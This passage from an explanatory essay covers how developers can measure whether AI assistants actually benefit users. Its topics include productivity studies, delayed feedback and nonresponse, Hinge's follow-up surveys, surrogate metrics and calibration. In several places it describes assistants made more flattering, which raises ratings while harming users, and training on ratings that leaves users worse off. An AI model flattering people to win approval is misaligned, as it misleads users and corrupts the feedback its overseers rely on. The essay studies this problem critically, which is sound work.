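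| | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 119 minutes |

After months of experience, the programmers had changed their estimates by only 4 of the 43 minutes needed to correct them. Experts did worse. Those in economics predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and those in machine learning predicted 38%. The study was small, and its margin of error ran from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown, but even with a 2% slowdown, the programmers would have been wrong to believe that AI saved them 20%.

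The measured times also came from the programmers, who reported how long they had spent on each task. They could say roughly how long a task had taken but not how long it would have taken without AI, because they never did the same task both ways. A customer can look at the television and see that it isn't 8K. But to answer "Did the AI save you time?" or "Are you happier with Tom than you would have been with someone else?", people have to compare what happened with something that didn't. The researchers got a better answer by asking how long each task took and making the comparison themselves.

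Some programmers may have found the work more pleasant with AI, so being slower doesn't mean they were worse off. The slowdown also doesn't describe current tools. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second study, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Programmers from the first study finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and newcomers finished 4% faster, though both margins of error included no change.

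METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI for $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore lost tasks on which AI was likely to help most.

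Surveys avoid this problem, but they again rely on people's own estimates. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the typical respondent said AI had tripled their speed and raised the value of their work by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question. Seven people reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have learned to distrust their impressions or corrected too far.

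### Delay, drop-out and cause

Feedback given in hindsight comes late, even when it is accurate. By the time users know whether career advice was good, the developer may have replaced the model that gave it. If developers ask sooner, users will have seen less of the outcome. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers should state openly whose welfare they are trying to improve and over what period. Developers who run a follow-up survey have to decide at least the period, because they must choose when to send it.

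Some people won't answer, and the average rating will be too high if dissatisfied users are less likely to reply. Imagine that 600 users would rate an assistant 6 out of 7 a year later and 400 would rate it 3, for an average of 4.8. If half the satisfied users reply but only a fifth of the others do, the average among the replies is 5.4. If all the dissatisfied users have deleted the app and none of them reply, the average is 6. Luettgau and colleagues lost few participants, but they had recruited people for a two-session study, and most chatbot users aren't recruited that way.

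The browser extension that Gebreegziabher and colleagues built shows how much feedback can disappear without anyone refusing to take part in the study. It recorded 182 conversations, but only 71 received both an immediate rating and a later one. To decide when to ask again, it looked for an email on the same topic and calculated

similarity = number of words in both texts / number of different words in either text

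The extension asked for a second rating only if the similarity was above 0.5. A conversation with 300 different words and a booking confirmation with 100 can't score more than 0.33, even if every word of the confirmation also appears in the conversation. This rule tends to miss long conversations, which may well be the ones about difficult decisions. The extension also missed conversations that people had on their phones.

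When asked, people sometimes had to reconstruct what they had originally wanted and which parts of the answer they had used. One participant took hotels and sights from an AI's travel plan but changed the schedule and checked prices elsewhere. If the trip went well, it would be hard to say how much the AI's plan had contributed. Another participant said the repeated questions had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her, so the survey was changing the opinions it was meant to record.

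A randomised trial of different versions of a model can show how each version affects users on average, though not which conversation helped Maya. It also needs many users. A change in style might shift immediate ratings by half a standard deviation, and an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 63 people per version. If the same change shifts people's satisfaction with their lives by a twentieth of a standard deviation, the same chance of detecting it requires about 6,300 people per version, all of whom must answer the survey.

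The dating app Hinge has used follow-up surveys since 2018. According to Elite Daily's *Hinge's Newest Feature*, the company found that people who exchange phone numbers meet four days later on average. So four days after an exchange, Hinge uses its "We Met" feature to ask whether the two have been on a date and how it went, in at most two questions. It keeps the answers private from other members and uses them to improve its recommendations. In 2026, Hinge still told users in its app listing to expect the question.

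This avoids several of the difficulties because the questions take seconds to answer, the date is recent, and the company knows which introduction led to it. Four days is an average, so many people won't have met by then, but they can report a date later.

The answers may not distinguish between dates very well. Engadget (2018) reported that in early tests, 90% of members called their first dates great and 72% wanted a second. When members call nine out of ten dates great, that answer doesn't help much in choosing between two men. By the formula for the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer, the first question yields at most 0.47 bits of information and the second at most 0.86, so it is more useful to ask Maya whether she wants to see Tom again.

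Both questions still measure people's reactions to one date, not their satisfaction with a relationship. To measure that, Hinge would have to ask again after a year or more, and by then the people in the happiest relationships would probably have deleted the app.

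## Choosing an elicitation method and checking it

Like Hinge, developers of AI systems can collect thousands of quick ratings but only a few reports of how things turned out, so they should use the few reports to find out what the quick ratings are worth. Someone building or auditing a preference dataset could take these steps:

1. Decide which outcome counts as success and when to measure it.
2. Measure that outcome for a random sample of users.
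3. Test whether each elicitation method predicts the outcome better than treating everyone alike does.
4. Test whether people's own stated preferences predict it better than a stranger's do.
5. Weight the signals by how well they predict the outcome, and check again whenever the system changes.

### Which outcome, and when

The outcome should suit the task. For code, it might be whether the program still works a week later. For Maya's question about her quarrel, it might be how she and Tom are getting on after a month. The developer should write down the outcome and the date it will be measured before looking at any results, because with five outcomes and four dates to choose from, almost any method will look best on at least one combination.

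Which version of a product wins a test can depend on when the results are measured. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. In one of its examples, Facebook switched off some of its quality controls, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

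The experts agreed that such reversals are rare. They happen mainly when a company changes the quality of its content, its prices or how aggressively it charges users. Making a chatbot more flattering is more like adding clickbait than redesigning a menu, so a developer should wait longer before judging a change in tone than a change in layout. To decide how long to wait, the developer could survey a few hundred people after a week, a month and three months, then use the earliest date after which the ranking of the versions stays the same.

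### Whom to ask

A small random sample is usually better than a large number of volunteers. Suppose a developer emails a survey to all 10,000 users and 8% reply, and the people who don't reply are half a point less satisfied than those who do. The average among the replies is then 0.46 points too high. If the developer instead picks 500 users at random and pays and reminds them until 80% answer, the same gap biases the average by only 0.10 points.

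The developer should also randomise what these users receive. If only people who ask for short answers get them, the developer can't tell whether the short answers satisfied them or whether people who like brevity are easier to please.

### What a personal measure has to beat

A measure of individual taste should be tested against the best available forecast that ignores who the user is. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) show why in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They used the PRISM data, in which 1,396 people said how important seven qualities of an AI's answers were to them and then rated 29,347 answers. A better model of what people like in general improved predictions of new choices by 1.11 percentage points, while personal information added at most 0.13 points. A developer who compared a sophisticated personalised model with a crude shared one could easily credit personalisation with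 the whole improvement.

The wording of the question mattered too. People who said a quality was a priority did not give higher ratings to answers that scored well on a text measure designed to capture it, though they did favour models that other participants saw as strong on it. Their priorities among the seven qualities also did not predict how much they rewarded length. But people whose written comments had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight. A developer who wants to know how users feel about length should therefore ask about it directly. These ratings were immediate, so they don't show which answers people were glad of later.

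The next test is to swap each user's stated preferences with those of another user who speaks the same language and brings similar tasks. The developer repeats the swap many times and calculates

p = (1 + number of swaps that predict at least as well) / (1 + number of swaps)

If 30 of 999 swaps predict satisfaction at least as well as the true pairing, p is 0.031. The size of the difference matters too. If people's own preferences correlate with their later satisfaction at 0.25 and strangers' preferences correlate with it at 0.22, almost all of the 0.25 comes from tastes that people share.

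A developer can also mismatch the qualities, for example by pairing how much someone values accuracy with how creative the answers are. When Zhao and colleagues did this with the speed-dating data, several matching scores still predicted attraction. Chen and colleagues include mismatched pairings among their checks because people may simply reward models that are good at everything.

### Short answers or long ones

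Even a stated preference that passes these tests may not improve any decision. Suppose a developer asks users whether they want short or long answers, and half choose each. The developer then gives every user one kind at random. A week later, the users rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, with these invented averages:

| | Given short answers | Given long answers | Gain from long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
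| Asked for short | 3.6 | 3.9 | +0.3 |
| Asked for long | 3.4 | 4.0 | +0.6 |

The stated preference predicts satisfaction to some extent, because long answers raise satisfaction by 0.3 points more for people who asked for them than for the others. But giving people the length they asked for produces an average satisfaction of 3.80, while giving everyone long answers produces 3.95. Assigning lengths at random produces about 3.73, so a developer who compared following requests only with random assignment would wrongly conclude that following requests was the best policy for satisfaction.

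Let d be the average gain from long answers across both groups, 0.45 in this example, and let m be each group's distance from that average, 0.15. The request has predictive validity if m is above zero. Following requests beats giving everyone long answers only if m is greater than d, because only then are the people who asked for short answers better off getting what they asked for. Here, m would have to more than triple.

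The two tests also need different numbers of people. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 1 point, the developer needs about 1,400 users for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference in gains between the groups. About 350 people who asked for short answers are enough for the same chance of detecting that long answers suit them better by 0.3 points.

This doesn't justify giving everyone long answers. With averages of 3.9 and 3.6, a large minority could still have been better off with short answers, perhaps because they read on a phone. Each user received only one kind, so the experiment can't identify these people. Satisfaction after a week may also not show whether the request served its purpose. Someone might ask for short answers to do more of the thinking themselves.

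An instruction can also be a decision, not just a forecast of satisfaction. When Maya tells an assistant to be brief, she is deciding how to spend her own time, and she is entitled to do that even if she would have rated longer answers higher. If an assistant quietly ignores instructions, people will have less reason to give any, an effect that would be hard to detect in a one-week trial.

A sensible policy would be to follow explicit requests and give long answers by default to people who have expressed no preference. The developer could also tell people who ask for short answers that others who made the same request were, on average, happier with long ones, and let them decide.

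### What each method is good for

| Method | What it captures | Cost | Typical failure | Sign of that failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating traits | Broad priorities | A few minutes per person | Nearly everyone values the same things | A stranger's ratings predict just as well |
| Written instructions | Firm limits and purposes | A few minutes per person | People leave out what they didn't think of | They reject results that follow their instructions |
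| Pairwise choice | Reactions to how two options look | Seconds per choice, but many choices | Flattery, length or confidence wins | Win rates rise but later satisfaction doesn't |
| Conjoint experiment | The average weight of each attribute | Careful design and hundreds of people | The display makes an attribute seem important | Weights change with the layout or mix of options |
| Interactive questions | Details the person wouldn't have mentioned | Several minutes per person | The system asks about things that don't affect its decision | It recommends the same thing whatever the answer |
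| Trial use | Reactions to real experience | Days or weeks, and a working product | Novelty makes the option seem better or worse | Ratings drift from week to week |
| Hindsight feedback | How things turned out | Long delays and repeated reminders | Unhappy people don't reply, or they lower their standards | Response rates differ between versions, or people's standards have fallen since the start |

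Written instructions suit facts and limits the person already knows, and pairwise choices suit results people can judge immediately. For advice about a career or a marriage, the developer needs trial use or feedback in hindsight from at least some people.

Letting users pick the method is a poor substitute for testing it. Participants in *Should I State or Should I Show?* greatly overestimated the gap in performance between written instructions and past choices, and often picked the one that worked less well for them.

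### Calibrating a cheap measure

Medical researchers often can't wait to see how long patients survive, so they measure an earlier "surrogate outcome", such as the size of a tumour. A developer can likewise use an immediate rating as a surrogate for later satisfaction if they first learn how the two are related.

Suppose 10,000 people rate a new version of an assistant from 1 to 5 straight after using it. The developer picks 500 of them at random and asks how satisfied they are a month later. With an earlier version, later satisfaction was roughly 1.9 + 0.5 × rating. The developer can combine the two samples like this:

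estimate = average predicted satisfaction of all 10,000 + average of (actual − predicted satisfaction) among the 500

If the average rating is 4.2, the average prediction is 4.0. If the 500 are 0.2 points less satisfied than predicted, the estimate drops to 3.8. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the prediction formula is poor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of this estimator that lets researchers choose how heavily to rely on the predictions.

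The cheap ratings make the estimate more precise, but only as far as they correlate with the real outcome. For a correlation r, and with a formula that fits well,

equivalent number of follow-ups = 1 / [(1 − r²)/500 + r²/10,000]

With a correlation of 0.9, the 500 follow-ups combined with the ratings are as informative as 2,170 follow-ups alone. With a correlation of 0.5, they are as informative as about 660, and with 0.2, only 520. This helps explain why, as *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) notes, the gains from adding predictions are often small or negligible in practice.

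Calibration can correct a measure whose scores are too high, but it can't add information the measure lacks. *Who Drifted* (2026) calibrated a cheap AI judge against a stronger one using 600 answers and tested the result on another 600. For helpfulness, the cheap judge's scores were informative but slightly too high, and calibration reduced its error by 19%. For verbosity, its scores contained almost no information, so calibration couldn't make them useful and the stronger judge was still necessary.

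### Doing without the follow-up

It would take even less work to learn once how early measures relate to the long-term outcome, then rely on the early measures alone. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions under which this works. It combines several early measures into a surrogate index, which is the long-term outcome predicted from those measures.

Suppose a developer uses past data to predict satisfaction after a year, and the coefficients are 0.2 for the immediate rating and 0.5 for usefulness after a week. A new version raises the rating by 0.3 and lowers usefulness by 0.2. Its predicted effect on satisfaction is 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.04, so the developer should reject it despite its better ratings.

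The method needs three assumptions. First, the developer must have assigned the versions at random, or adjusted for every relevant difference between the people who got them. Second, the new version must affect the long-term outcome only through the early measures. Third, the early measures must predict the outcome in the same way for the new users as they did in the past data. Flattery could violate the second assumption. If it makes Maya less willing to apologise to Tom, it can harm her in a way that her rating doesn't reflect.

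Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one of four sites, Riverside, and predicted them using the relationship between early and late results at the other three. With six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. But having a job now is closely related to having one later, and the link between liking an answer now and being glad of it in a year may be much weaker.

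Netflix had similar success with an early measure that closely resembled its target. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used the first 14 days of 200 experiments to predict results over 63 days. The predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Such agreement was easier to reach because most changes had no significant effect and the first 14 days were part of the 63-day average. The early data identified 65% of the changes that the full results supported. Of the changes that the early data supported, the full results confirmed 79%, and none was significantly harmful.

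Sigerson and colleagues report that it is often hard to find a better predictor of a later outcome than an early measurement of the same outcome. A developer who cares about users' satisfaction after a year should therefore ask them how satisfied they are after a week, rather than rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or time spent in the app.

### Why a good predictor can be a bad target

A measure can predict satisfaction among ordinary users even if a developer who raises it doesn't make them more satisfied. For example, enthusiastic people may give high ratings today and also be satisfied in a year. Making the assistant more flattering raises their ratings without making anyone more enthusiastic. If the flattery also does harm, ratings go up while satisfaction goes down, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding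 Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same danger for platforms whose short-term engagement rises while they lose users in the long run.

An expert at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave a simpler example. Suppose people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but that increase wouldn't show whether day-60 activity would also rise. The experts therefore preferred to check past experiments to see whether changes that raised the early measure also raised the later one. Few companies have run enough long experiments to do this well, but even one or two such experiments can show whether a surrogate is working.

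A developer can also check each new version directly. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose measuring the actual outcome for a small sample from every version and testing whether the average difference between actual and predicted outcomes is zero. If it isn't, the developer should recalibrate the predictions or report no figure for that version.

They tested this with five versions of a chatbot answering 4,961 prompts. A calibration learned from the first version held for three of the others. It failed for the remaining one, which they had told to be unhelpful and whose true average was 0.31 below the prediction. With expensive scores for only 5% of the answers, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time, at a fourteenth of the cost of scoring everything. But the expensive scores came from OpenAI's GPT-5, not from people reporting their later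 satisfaction, so the study supports the statistical method without showing how well any quick score predicts that satisfaction.

A check with few follow-ups can detect only large errors in predicted satisfaction. If predictions typically miss an individual's satisfaction by 0.9 points, the average error across 100 follow-ups has a standard error of 0.09, so an overestimate of 0.35 would be obvious. For an 80% chance of detecting an overestimate of 0.1, the developer would need about 635 follow-ups. An average error of zero can also hide errors that cancel out, for example if a version is worse than predicted for people with personal problems and better for programmers. Checking the main groups separately would reveal this. The check is most important after training on the ratings, because Liang and colleagues found that such training can raise ratings while leaving users worse off.

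### Weighting the signals

When a quick measure and the real outcome disagree about which version is better, the right weights depend on the size of the experiment. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, derives them for Netflix. The quick measure deserves more weight the better it tracks the real outcome, and less as the experiment grows and the real outcome becomes easier to measure. In one of the settings that Chou simulates, the true effects on the two measures correlate at 0.8. The formula then gives the quick measure about 93% of the weight with 1,000 people per group, but only 11% with 20,000. (The exact shares depend on the units of each measure.)

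To predict what suits an individual, a developer can use the follow-up sample to estimate

later satisfaction = b₀ + b₁ × shared forecast + b₂ × fit with stated preferences + b₃ × fit with past choices

The shared forecast is what the developer would predict for anyone. The coefficients are the weights, and the developer should test them on people whose data weren't used to estimate them. If including stated preferences (the b₂ term) doesn't improve the forecast for those people, the developer may still have good reason to follow explicit instructions.

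Zhao and colleagues cite research on life satisfaction that casts doubt on using people's own importance ratings as the weights instead. Rohrer and Schmukle (2018) found that weighting people's satisfaction with each area of life by how important they said that area was did not bring the total closer to their overall life satisfaction.

The weights may also differ between groups. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that stated and revealed preferences correlated at 0.11 among people who were comfortable with AI and at −0.55 among those who were not. If that holds in other samples, giving stated preferences the same weight for everyone would serve the second group badly.

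Finally, a few ratings from one person should move the forecast only a little. The share of the way to move from the average user's estimate towards that person's own is

share = variance of true tastes / (variance of true tastes + variance of one rating's noise / number of ratings)

If true tastes vary between people with a variance of 0.04 and the noise in one rating has a variance of 1, the best estimate of a person's taste lies 19% of the way from the group average to that person's own average after six ratings, and 80% of the way after 100. Chen and colleagues' participants had a median of six conversations each. They differed consistently in how much they rewarded features such as length, but six conversations were too few to estimate any one person's tastes well.
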